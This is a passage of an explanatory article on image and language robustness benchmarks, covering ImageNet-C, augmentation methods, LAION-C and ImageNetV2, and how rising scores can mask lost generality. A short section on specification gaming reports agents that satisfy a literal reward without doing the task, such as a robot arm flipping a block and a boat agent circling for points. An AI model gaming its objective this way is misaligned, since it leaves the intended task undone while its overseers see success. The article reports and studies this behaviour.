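# Robustness benchmarks in language and vision: how rising scores can hide a loss of generality

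## Benchmarks as stand-ins for robustness and general ability

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed task, test set and scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. The score usually stands in for a broader ability that nobody can measure directly, such as recognising objects in any photograph or answering any sensible question. Developers measure accuracy on thousands of chosen photographs or questions and treat the result as a sign of how the model would do on the rest. Robustness is how well performance holds up when inputs differ from those in the training data. Researchers assess it in the same way, using a sample of difficult inputs to represent all the difficulties a model might encounter.

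Using a benchmark score as a stand-in for robustness or general ability depends on the two rising together. They often do, but developers are also trying to raise the score itself, and some ways of raising it leave the model's performance on other inputs unchanged or make it worse.

### Training set, test set, leaderboard

Moritz Hardt, in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, describes the basic procedure as one simple trick. Researchers split their data into a training set and a test set. Developers may use the training set however they like, but researchers use the test set only to rank the finished models. A model that has only memorised its training examples gains no advantage on the test set.

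Splitting data this way was already an old practice by the late 1980s. According to Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, the change was that a whole field began reusing the same public datasets, which became easy once David Aha, a graduate student, put a collection of them online. DARPA, the American defence research agency, made a similar change. After funding machine vision and translation projects that promised much and achieved little, it asked for results on narrow, concrete problems, scored on data the competing teams had not seen.

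*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four parts of a benchmark: a learning problem, a dataset with a standard split, a metric, and a leaderboard that publicly ranks models by score. ImageNet, the most influential benchmark in computer vision, has all four. The problem is to assign a photograph to one of 1,000 classes. The photographs came from web search engines, and at least ten paid online workers checked each label. The metric is top-5 error, the share of images for which the official label is not among the model's five guesses. The best reported error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet beat its rivals by about ten percentage points.

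What does a figure like 3.57% estimate? Write f for the model, xᵢ for a test image, yᵢ for its label and ℓ for the penalty the metric assigns to a prediction. The score on n test images is the empirical error:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

A benchmark score is meant to estimate a model's expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is the average penalty over an endless supply of new images from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions under which the average error on the test set is a fair estimate of the expected error. The test data must be independent of the model, the examples must be independent draws from one distribution, and there must be enough of them. ImageNet does well on the third condition, with roughly 100 test images per class. It does less well on the first, since researchers worked with the same data for years and could adapt their designs to earlier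 results.

Even when all three conditions hold, the estimate covers only new images from the same source. Later inputs often differ systematically from the training inputs, which researchers call distribution shift. An ordinary test set contains no such shift because it is drawn from the same pool as the training set. Inputs of a kind absent from the training data are called out-of-distribution. The same problem occurs with text. *Why External Validity Matters for Machine Learning Evaluation* (Liao, Taori and Schmidt, 2022) cites question-answering models that were trained on SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, and did poorly on Reddit posts and New York Times articles.

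### Four kinds of robustness

Researchers have built separate benchmarks for different sorts of shift, and four kinds come up again and again.

- Image corruption: noise, blur, fog or heavy compression degrades a photograph without changing what is in it. ImageNet-C, a corrupted copy of ImageNet's test images, is the best-known benchmark here.
- Natural change of setting: the images are clean, but they come from another place, period, camera or method of collection.
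- Adversarial perturbation: someone computes a small change to the input, often too faint for a person to notice, with the aim of making the model fail.
- Linguistic variation: the same question arrives in different words, or with its parts in a different order.

Freiesleben and Zezulka report from several earlier experiments that the performance of ImageNet models drops sharply under corruption and adversarial perturbation. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) observe that exams written for people rarely ask the same question in several wordings, while language models are known to be sensitive to minor changes of wording. A benchmark borrowed from a human exam will therefore miss this sensitivity unless its designers add reworded questions.

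Each of the four has endless instances. No one can list every corruption, let alone every paraphrase, so the people who build a robustness benchmark have to choose certain corruptions at certain strengths, a method of attack, or a set of rewordings, and what they leave out matters as much as what they include.

### The benchmark as a specification

A specification is a statement of what a system should do, precise enough to build or train against. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a policy brief by Rudner and Toner (2021), distinguishes three levels. The ideal specification is what the designers want, the design specification is the measurable proxy they write down, and the revealed specification is what the finished system actually does. In the brief's image example, the designers want a model that classifies any image correctly, and their written proxy is a model with the fewest errors on a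 given set of labelled images.

Rudner and Toner are writing about the objective function, the quantity that training minimizes. A benchmark is a second written proxy, used to evaluate the trained model. ImageNet's designers wanted to capture image classification in general, but the dataset is quite specific. Of its 1,000 classes, 120 are dog breeds, which the curators included to make the task harder. Each image has one official label, though by one estimate about 20% of the images have several plausible ones. Under the top-5 rule, a model succeeds if any of its five guesses matches the official label. Freiesleben and Zezulka give the example of a photograph labelled "miniature schnauzer". Guesses of miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan count as a success. If the picture shows a dog sitting in a street, guesses of standard schnauzer, giant schnauzer, mailbox, street sign and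 Irish terrier are all reasonable, but they count as a failure.

The metric alone can make a benchmark a poor measure of what it is meant to test. BLEU and ROUGE are standard automatic metrics for machine translation and summarisation. Liao and colleagues collect findings that neither agrees closely with expert judgement, and that BLEU has sometimes ranked translation systems differently from human judges. A developer who raises such a score may be making the output worse to read.

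Optimisation then acts on the written version in two ways. The training algorithm adjusts the model to reduce its errors on the training images, and researchers keep the designs that do well on the test set and drop the others. For example, researchers adopted dropout and batch normalisation, two training techniques that became standard in deep learning, because they improved ImageNet results. Through researchers' choices alone, a benchmark can shape a model even when the training data contains no test images.

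### Goodhart's law and specification gaming

The general worry about turning a measure into a goal is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s, several central banks set targets for the money supply based on its past relationship with the rest of the economy, and that relationship then broke down. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart remarked that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..." (printed in Goodhart, 1984, *Problems of Monetary Management*). He later described the remark as a humorous throwaway line, in an account reposted online as *goodharts law* (2018).

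In the same account, some weakening was to be expected given the oil shock and inflation of those years, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdowns seemed worst for precisely the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. Showing the same effect in machine learning requires a similar comparison. A model may do worse on new photographs simply because they are harder, whether or not anybody had tuned it towards the old ones.

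Goodhart's law has a blunter popular form, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper on audit in British universities, *'Improving ratings'*. Goodhart described a tendency in a relationship between two quantities, which is more useful for benchmarks, where the relationship is that models with higher scores also do better elsewhere. Pressure to raise scores can weaken that relationship a little, a lot or hardly at all, and only measurement can show how much. The popular form is too strong as a universal rule. Hardt notes that ImageNet supported real improvements for nearly a decade under intense competitive pressure, and that its ranking of models largely carries over to other datasets. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) allows for degrees, describing people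 who use a metric to improve a system until further optimisation is "ineffective or harmful". A benchmark gain can go wrong in either way.

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, is a closely related problem. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define it in *Specification gaming* as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one experiment, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down instead of stacking it. In a boat-racing game, an agent that earned points for hitting green blocks along the course kept circling to hit the same ones and never finished the race.

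Specification gaming and Goodhart's law both involve a proxy that stops tracking its purpose under optimisation, but they describe different things. Specification gaming is a behaviour of a particular system, and an observer who watches the arm flip the block can see that the task remains undone. Goodhart's law concerns the correlation between the proxy and its purpose, which can weaken even when the system exploits no loophole. Suppose a developer trains an image classifier on blurred photographs and its score on a blur benchmark rises. The classifier has become better at recognising blurred photographs, as the benchmark requires, but the score is now a poorer guide to how it handles snow or glare.

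Whether a loophole matters depends on what the score is for. Krakovna and colleagues make this point about Atari games, which researchers use to compare learning algorithms. An unexpected exploit is a good sign if the aim is to measure how well an algorithm maximises whatever objective it receives, but a failure if somebody wants a particular task done, such as stacking blocks.

### Construct and external validity

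Psychologists have long faced the same problem with intelligence and personality tests, and benchmark researchers have borrowed their terms. Construct validity is how well a score measures the quality it is said to measure. External validity is how well a result on one test set holds on others.

Freiesleben and Zezulka treat construct validity as a property of an interpretation, so that the same score can support one claim and fail to support another. They write the idea as M(F) ∧ A → I. The measurements M on a set of models F, together with some assumptions A, must imply the inference I. For the claim "this model has a low error rate on ImageNet-like images", the three statistical conditions on the test data are enough. The claim "this model is good at image classification" needs more. Performance has to hold up on other relevant datasets and under other metrics, which is external validity.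 The benchmark also has to cover the essential aspects of the task, a requirement they call content validity. (The journal version of the paper renames these two "extrapolation" and "conceptualization".)

External validity alone cannot show that a benchmark score reflects general ability at a task. Liao and colleagues distinguish a task, such as image classification, from a learning problem, which is one dataset with one metric. External validity links one learning problem to another, so a result could carry over to ten more datasets that all share the same limitation. If they all allowed only one label per picture, for example, none would show how well a model handles cluttered scenes. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet error rates do not give error rates for image classification in general, and that claims about which model is better have firmer support.

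Many papers that introduce benchmarks offer no evidence that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. The exact percentages are uncertain, because two reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately (a chance-corrected agreement of 0.52 on a sample of 46 papers). The review also found that 27.0% of the benchmarks drew at least partly on whatever data was easy to get. It illustrates the risk with AIME, a school mathematics competition that forbids calculators. AIME problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a score on them does not predict performance with larger numbers, where language models have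 struggled.

### Narrow gains and losses of generality

All of this can be put into one line of arithmetic. Call performance over the whole range of inputs that a benchmark is meant to stand for the target performance, T. Let the benchmark cover a share w of that range, counting inputs by how much they matter. Let B be performance on the covered part and E performance elsewhere in the range. When a developer changes a model,

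ΔT = w · ΔB + (1 − w) · ΔE

where Δ means "change in". The leaderboard contains ΔB and nothing else.

Suppose that ten types of image corruption matter equally in practice and a benchmark includes three of them, so the fraction it covers, w, is 0.3. A developer retrains a model, and its accuracy rises from 70% to 80% on those three types but falls from 60% to 55% on the other seven. The model gains 10 points on the leaderboard, but its average accuracy over all ten types falls slightly, from 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 60% = 63% to 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 55% = 62.5%.

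The outcome turns on what happened to the seven corruptions outside the benchmark:

| Change on the three benchmark corruptions | Change on the other seven | Change over all ten | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | +10 | +10 | general gain |
| +10 | 0 | +3 | narrow gain |
| +10 | −2 | +1.6 | loss of generality, target performance still up |
| +10 | −5 | −0.5 | loss of generality, target performance down |

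A narrow gain is a benchmark gain with no change elsewhere. It is a real improvement, but the leaderboard overstates the overall gain by a factor of 1/w. A loss of generality is a benchmark gain that comes with lower performance on other inputs in the intended range. Overall performance can still rise in this case, as the third row shows. It falls when the drop elsewhere exceeds w/(1 − w) times the benchmark gain, which in this example is about 4.3 points. This threshold is lower when the benchmark's share is smaller. At w = 0.1, a drop of little more than one point elsewhere cancels a ten-point gain on the benchmark.

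In practice, w is rarely known. A developer can count corruption types, but there is no agreed inventory of all the images or questions a model ought to handle, and developers with different users would weight the same inventory differently. The sign of ΔE is easier to establish, since it requires only testing the model on relevant inputs from outside the benchmark before and after the change. The earlier test is essential because a gap between the benchmark score and the outside score may mean only that the outside inputs are harder. In the example, the model scores 80 on the benchmark and 55 elsewhere, a gap of 25 points, but a gap of 10 existed before the change.

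## Training images that resemble the test corruptions

Researchers have made this before-and-after comparison for image corruptions, where new inputs from outside the benchmark are easy to produce. Most of the work starts from ImageNet-C. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced it as a standard test of how well image classifiers perform on degraded photographs.

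### How ImageNet-C is built and scored

ImageNet-C consists of damaged copies of ImageNet's validation images, the public set on which researchers usually report accuracy. Software applies 15 types of damage: three kinds of noise, four of blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), four weather effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital effects (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each type comes at five severities, which makes 75 damaged copies of every image.

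The standard score is the mean corruption error, or mCE. Write E(f, c, s) for the share of images that model f misclassifies under corruption c at severity s. Hendrycks and Dietterich add up the errors over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, the 2012 network:

CE(f, c) = [E(f, c, 1) + … + E(f, c, 5)] / [E(AlexNet, c, 1) + … + E(AlexNet, c, 5)]

The mCE is the average CE over the 15 corruptions, written as a percentage. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by definition. Dividing by AlexNet's error rate adjusts for difficulty, since fog often hides the object in a picture and a change of brightness rarely does. ResNet-50, the standard network in most of the ImageNet experiments below, had an mCE of 76.7. On clean images it made 55% as many errors as AlexNet (23.9% against 43.5%), so its relative lead was much smaller on corrupted images.

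ImageNet-C is meant to measure how models handle corruptions they were not trained on. Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote that progress on it "should indicate general robustness gains", because the corruptions are diverse and numerous. They therefore discouraged training on the 15 corruptions and told anyone who did so to disclose it. They allowed training on other distortions, such as uniform noise. The rule covers only the 15 named operations, so developers can still train on different operations that produce similar images.

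### What training on noise does to fog

There was already evidence that training a network on one corruption teaches it little about others. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), networks trained on one distortion generally did no better on the rest, and sometimes did worse. A network trained on uniform noise stayed close to chance on salt-and-pepper noise, and vice versa, even though both are random noise in individual pixels.

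In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, with Gaussian noise added to the images. They then tested it on CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of the dataset. The added noise raised average accuracy under corruption from 77.3% to 82.9%. Accuracy rose from 67.7% to 92.3% on shot noise, but fell from 90.0% to 71.9% on fog and from 82.3% to 57.0% on contrast changes. In an experiment on ImageNet, average accuracy also rose, while accuracy on fog and contrast fell by about nine or ten points.

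This is a loss of generality for anyone who wants a model that copes with all kinds of bad images. It shows up only because the benchmark happens to include fog and contrast. On a benchmark with only noise and glass blur, the same network would have looked like a clear success.

The size of the improvement also depends on the scoring rule. Yin and colleagues also computed an mCE for these networks, using the normally trained network as the reference instead of AlexNet. By that measure, the score improves only from 100 to 98.3. Errors on fog nearly tripled, from 10.0% to 28.1%, and this increase gets a lot of weight because it is divided by the reference network's low error rate.

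They explain this in terms of spatial frequency, meaning how fine or coarse the detail in an image is. Relative to the content of natural photographs, noise mostly disturbs fine detail. A network trained on noisy images learns to ignore fine detail and depend on coarse structure, which fog and low contrast disturb. Filtering out fine detail before images reached the network similarly improved results on most blurs and worsened them on fog and low contrast.

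Training on images that share a corruption's frequency profile is not enough to prepare a network for that corruption. Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same frequency profile as fog. Under the frequency account, this should have helped with fog, but accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%.

### AugMix and DeepAugment

If training on one distortion is too narrow, a natural remedy is to train on many. AugMix, which Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, proposed, builds varied images out of simple operations such as rotating, shifting or reducing the number of colours. For each training image, the procedure is:

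1. Draw three random chains of one to three operations, and apply each chain to its own copy of the image.
2. Blend the three copies using random weights.
3. Blend the result with the original, again in a random proportion. This keeps the object recognisable, whereas a long sequence of operations tends to wreck the picture.
4. Repeat the whole process to get a second altered version.
5. Train the network to classify the original, with a penalty if its predictions for the original and the two altered versions disagree.

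The penalty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the predicted class probabilities for the three versions and M is their average, the penalty is the mean of KL(pᵢ‖M). KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty is zero when the three predictions are identical.

To follow the benchmark's rule, Hendrycks and colleagues removed the operations that overlapped with ImageNet-C, including contrast and brightness, and used no noise or blur. AugMix lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) from 80.6 to 68.4, though their baseline network was somewhat worse than the original one. Error on clean images also fell, from 23.9% to 22.4%. On CIFAR-10-C, random chains of operations alone cut a different network's error from 26.9% to 17.0%. Adding blending reduced it to 13.1%, and adding the penalty as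 well reduced it to 11.2%.

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) introduced DeepAugment, which distorts training images using two neural networks. One compresses and reconstructs images, and the other sharpens low-resolution ones. As the networks process an image, DeepAugment randomly zeroes, negates or transposes some of their weights or internal signals. The output is still recognisable but has odd distortions that would be hard to design by hand. The classifier then trains on the clean and distorted images together.

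In the DeepAugment experiments, a baseline ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7. AugMix reduced it to 65.3, DeepAugment to 60.4, and the two together to 53.6. The combination needs no new photographs, and on a larger network it reached 44.5, against 51.7 for the same network pretrained on about a billion Instagram images.

The same paper has some evidence that the gains extend beyond the benchmark. The team collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr. With both methods, ResNet-50's error on them fell from 58.7% to 51.7%, while its average error on ImageNet-C's four artificial blurs fell from 65% to 45%. The improvement on real blur was about a third as large in percentage points. Augmentation did little for some natural shifts, such as photographs from another country.

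### Measuring how close an augmentation is to a corruption

AugMix blends shifted copies of an image, and the result can look much like motion blur, even though AugMix contains no blur operation. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) began with this observation in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. They trained CIFAR-10 networks on one type of operation at a time, overlaid as in AugMix, and tested them on motion blur. Geometric operations, such as shifts, helped a great deal, while colour operations did not help at all.

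To study this systematically they needed a number for how similar two image operations are. They took a network trained with only the default augmentation and used its last hidden layer, the list of numbers from which it makes its final decision, as a description φ(x) of an image x. An operation t is then described by the average change it causes:

F(t) = average over images x of [φ(t(x)) − φ(x)]

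Two operations are similar if their F values are close together, whatever the code behind them looks like.

An augmentation method produces a whole cloud of operations, so one more choice is needed. Comparing the centre of the cloud with the centre of the corruption turns out to be a poor guide. Mintun and colleagues showed this with a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur. As they reduced the share of impulse noise in training, the distance between the centres grew steadily, but the network's error on impulse noise stayed low until the share was almost zero. A few relevant examples were enough. They therefore used the distance from the corruption to the nearest operation in a large sample A from the augmentation method, and called it the minimal sample distance:

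MSD(A, C) = minimum over a in A of ‖F(a) − average of F(c) over c in C‖

Here C is the set of random variations of one corruption, and the sample A contained 100,000 operations.

They then built 512 augmentation methods, one from each subset of nine simple operations, trained a network on each, and compared the distance with the error on CIFAR-10-C. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation was above 0.6, so networks trained on closer augmentations generally made fewer errors. It was 0.90 for impulse noise and 0.86 for motion blur. The correlation was weaker for brightness (0.27), JPEG compression (0.33) and pixelation (0.35). Mintun and colleagues suggest that brightness varies too much from picture to picture for an average to capture it.

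A further experiment makes resemblance the likely cause of the correlation across training methods. Mintun and colleagues sampled 100,000 AugMix operations, sorted them by distance to the CIFAR-10-C corruptions, and trained networks on small subsets. About 100 of the closest operations were enough to beat ordinary AugMix by around one point. Training on the most distant ones lowered performance by about five points.

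The usual precaution is to exclude training operations that share a name with a test corruption. This looks weak, because AugMix did it and still kept operations whose results resemble the test images. That broke no rule, and there is no sign that the operations were chosen for their resemblance. Still, part of AugMix's score reflects it.

### Corruptions chosen to be unlike ImageNet-C

Mintun and colleagues measured the size of that part by building a second benchmark, ImageNet-C-bar (usually written with a bar over the C), from corruptions very different from those in ImageNet-C. They adapted 30 new corruptions from image filters and noise generators available online. They then assembled 100,000 candidate benchmarks of ten corruptions each and kept only those on which a normally trained network made about as many errors as on ImageNet-C. For each new corruption, they measured the distance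 to the most similar corruption in ImageNet-C, and they kept the ten that added most to the overall distance. The ten include plasma noise, a checkerboard of blanked-out squares, concentric sine waves, and the rippled light seen through water.

The comparison is fair for two reasons. The baseline error is almost the same on both benchmarks, 58.1% and 57.7%, so the new one is no harder for an ordinary network. The team also fixed the selection procedure before looking at how any augmentation method performed.

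They tested AugMix, DeepAugment and four other methods. AutoAugment applies a mixture of image operations that an algorithm tuned for accuracy on clean images. Stylized-ImageNet repaints training photographs in the style of artworks. Patch Gaussian adds Gaussian noise to a random square of the image, and ANT adds noise from a generator trained to confuse the classifier. The table below gives ResNet-50's errors as percentages, not divided by AlexNet's, and the gains are reductions in error from the baseline.

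| Method | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, ImageNet-C-bar | Gain, ImageNet-C | Gain, ImageNet-C-bar | Largest rise in error on one new corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 | 1.3 |
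| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 | 7.5 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 | 4.5 |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 | 0.5 |

Every method's advantage shrank. AugMix and DeepAugment, separately or together, kept between 55% and 60% of theirs. Patch Gaussian kept about an eighth. It had been level with AugMix on ImageNet-C and was more than four points behind on the new corruptions, where even AutoAugment overtook it. (The figures for ANT and DeepAugment come from networks that their own developers had trained with different settings, so comparisons between those rows and the rest are rougher.)

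By the definitions used here, no method in the table shows a loss of generality on average, since each still beats the baseline across the ten new corruptions. Patch Gaussian comes closest to a narrow gain. The gains from AugMix and DeepAugment are partly general, but ImageNet-C overstates them. On some individual corruptions, however, methods did worse than the baseline. ANT raised the error on the checkerboard corruption from 49.4% to 56.9%. In the CIFAR-10 version of the experiment, Patch Gaussian raised the error under chromatic aberration, a colour-fringing effect of lenses, from 42.9% to 59.5%, even though it improved the overall score on the standard benchmark by ten points.

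The averages also depend heavily on two of the ten corruptions, blue noise and the checkerboard. Blue noise is rather like impulse noise, and Mintun and colleagues concede that their measure may not have captured the similarity. Without these two corruptions, AutoAugment's error is 57.3% and Patch Gaussian's is 57.2%, against 57.4% for the baseline, so on the other eight both methods' gains are narrow in the strict sense. AugMix's error is still about three points lower than the baseline's.

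The drop seems to be specific to augmentation. To check whether the new corruptions are just harder for any strong model, Mintun and colleagues tested five models whose robustness comes mainly from other sources, such as more data or a different architecture. Three did better on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, one did about the same, and one was about a point worse.

The shrinkage is probably smaller for ordinary bad photographs than for these corruptions. Mintun and colleagues chose the corruptions for being far from ImageNet-C, so they are an extreme sample of what lies outside it, and few users will ever encounter images with concentric sine waves.

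### Robustness does spread among similar corruptions

More encouragingly, the same experiments showed that networks did not need to train on the exact corruption. Training on a simple operation also made them robust to more complicated ones that were perceptually similar. Including many irrelevant operations did little harm, as long as a few relevant ones were present. In the subset experiment, about 1,000 random AugMix operations worked as well as the millions that ordinary training would draw. A broad augmentation method can therefore cover many groups of corruptions at once, with only a small loss of robustness to each. This is consistent with the table, where the broader methods kept more of their advantage.

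Yin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained networks on all the CIFAR-10-C corruptions they could apply during training except one, then tested them on the one left out. Accuracy on the omitted corruption rose from 54% to 90% for impulse noise and from 73% to 94% for Gaussian blur. But the training set still included other noises and blurs, so the networks again gained robustness to corruptions similar to those they had trained on. No other corruption in the benchmark closely resembles fog, and accuracy on fog barely changed (90.0% to 90.6%).

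Mintun and colleagues treat the problem as a second learning task, in which augmentations are the training examples and corruptions are the test examples, so ImageNet-C has a test set of 15 items. They recommend holding back a separate group of dissimilar corruptions for the final test. Researchers have partly followed this advice. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), which proposes a new training method, evaluates it on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-C-bar and 12 corruptions that imitate three-dimensional effects. All three sets are public, so later developers can still adapt to them.

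### Blur and compression in web-scale training data

In the examples so far, training images resembled the test images because developers altered them. Larger datasets already contain similar images without any alteration. ImageNet-C was a fair test of unfamiliar inputs when models trained on ImageNet, which consists mostly of clean photographs. Many vision models now train on hundreds of millions of images from the web, where blurry, noisy and heavily compressed pictures are common.

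Li, Klein and colleagues (*LAION-C*, 2025) searched LAION-400M, one of these web datasets, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related words, and easily found matching images for all four corruption categories. They also compared the datasets using Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart two collections of images lie in a network's feature space. The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for their own benchmark of new distortions.

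As with a classifier deliberately trained on blur, a high score is then a poor predictor of performance on unfamiliar corruptions. The score could come from a general ability to handle damaged images or from training on these particular kinds of damage, and we cannot tell which from ImageNet-C alone.

Familiarity has not made models immune, though. Results from 2026 on models that process both images and text are mixed:

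- *Beyond Feature Fidelity* (2026) measured one such model on GQA, a set of questions about photographs. Accuracy was nearly flat as JPEG compression got stronger (57.6%, 58.6% and 58.1% at three severities) but fell from 59.3% to 55.3% between the mildest and strongest blur. It even rose, from 56.8% to 60.5%, as overexposure got worse.
- In *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), the strongest zoom blur cost InternVL3.5-8B, a fairly small model, 12.3 percentage points on MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions with images. Gemma3-12B lost 9.9.
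- *SwordBench* (2026) tried 19 corruptions, the original 15 and four that Hendrycks and Dietterich had supplied as extras. In its tests on two visual concepts, only Gaussian and shot noise lowered accuracy consistently across different models.

The odd result for overexposure may be due to chance, but it has precedents. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which moderate image damage sometimes made a model more accurate. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a test of 14 corruptions on seven benchmarks in which accuracy and robustness were only weakly related. JPEG compression fits well with the argument that models cope better with corruptions that appear in their training images. Blur is just as easy to find on the web, but strong blur still does damage, perhaps because it removes information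 needed to answer detailed questions.

### LAION-C: distortions designed to be new

Li and colleagues responded by designing six distortions so artificial that they should be rare even on the web:

- **Mosaic** replaces each tile of the image with a different picture of a similar average colour.
- **Glitched** shifts random strips of the image sideways and pulls the colour channels apart.
- **Vertical lines** redraws the image as short, bent line segments.
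- **Geometric shapes** covers the image with 150 to 1,000 overlapping circles, squares and stars.
- **Stickers** pastes 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs over it.
- **Luminance checkerboard** makes alternate squares of a grid much lighter or darker.

Each distortion comes at five strengths. At the top strength, stickers and shapes cover more than 90% of the object. The task is to sort each image into one of 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat or chair, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. The broad classes allowed the team to test people as well, since people can't learn 1,000 ImageNet categories for a short experiment.

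Nineteen students took part in a darkened booth. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds, then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They earned a cash bonus for blocks in which they did well. A warm-up session used other distortions so that they could not practise on the tested ones. The experiment produced 11,400 answers. Each person saw only two of the six distortions, so the overall "best human" score combines the best performer on each.

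| Accuracy (%) | EVA-G | EVA02-L | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | ResNet-50 | Best human | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 48.8 | 53.6 | 42.8 | 34.9 | 28.0 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Vertical lines | 53.6 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 37.0 | 18.8 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Glitched | 70.8 | 78.2 | 65.1 | 46.2 | 20.8 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Luminance | 97.2 | 93.6 | 80.1 | 84.4 | 23.4 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
| Shapes | 81.0 | 76.4 | 54.2 | 60.9 | 21.2 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
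| Stickers | 53.4 | 40.6 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 7.0 | 35.7 | 29.1 |
| All six | 67.5 | 66.8 | 54.1 | 50.2 | 19.9 | 55.2 | 47.0 |

This result is evidence that progress on corruptions has not come only from familiarity with the test. The best models beat the best human observers by about 12 points overall, on distortions that were probably absent from the models' training data. A few years earlier, people had been far ahead of models on distorted images. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, general-purpose systems from 2024 that are now several generations old, both beat the average person. ResNet-50 scored about 20%, so the newer models handle unfamiliar distortions much better, an improvement that ImageNet-C could not have shown because its corruptions are familiar to models.

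Models are far ahead on the luminance checkerboard, shapes and stickers, about level on vertical lines and glitched images, and behind on mosaics. Shapes and stickers both cover parts of the image, and the EVA models learned through masked image modelling, in which a network fills in hidden parts of an image. Li and colleagues mention this as a possible reason for the models' success with covered objects. If they are right, stickers and shapes are less new to these models than they look, which would be another example of the resemblance Mintun described. But the evidence is mixed, because the large version of BEiT-v2, another model family trained on hidden patches, scored 43.8% on stickers and only 11.8% on shapes.

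Models also seem to recognise objects differently from people. They tend to make mistakes on different images, and when stickers hide nearly all of an object, some models still name it correctly, apparently from bits of background. A model that relies on background would fail on a boat photographed in a car park, so whether this counts as robustness depends on the use.

The two benchmarks still rank models fairly similarly. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.66, which means that about 83% of pairs were in the same order on both.

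LAION-C is as vulnerable to targeted training as ImageNet-C. To check that the distorted images still contained enough information to classify, Li and colleagues trained a large model on about 336,000 ImageNet pictures with the six distortions applied. Its average accuracy rose from 57% to 88%, far higher than that of any model in the table or any person in the experiment. Li and colleagues ask other developers not to train on the distortions. Hendrycks and Dietterich made a similar request for ImageNet-C.

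## Natural image shifts and what one test set says about another

ImageNet-C and LAION-C consist of existing pictures that software has corrupted. Photographs from a new source differ from ImageNet's naturally, and most users of an image classifier will encounter these differences far more often than artificial noise. Researchers have studied how well scores carry over to new photographs by collecting new test images and by training the same model designs on entirely different data.

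### A second test set for ImageNet

The mildest change is a new set of photographs collected in the same way as the old one. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built such a set, ImageNetV2, to find out whether years of tuning on the same validation images had inflated the scores (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019).

The team repeated the original procedure as closely as it could. It took candidate images from the photo-sharing site Flickr, using only photographs uploaded at around the same time as ImageNet's. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, looked at grids of 48 images and selected those that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each image. The grids also contained old validation images, so the team could measure how often workers selected those. For each class, it then drew ten new images with a spread of selection rates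 similar to that of the old ones and removed wrong labels by hand.

On the 10,000 new images, accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Its top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a drop equal to about five years of progress. In a similar replication of CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points.

To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the change in error into three parts. Write S and S′ for the old and new test sets, D and D′ for the sources they come from, and L for a model's error:

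L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

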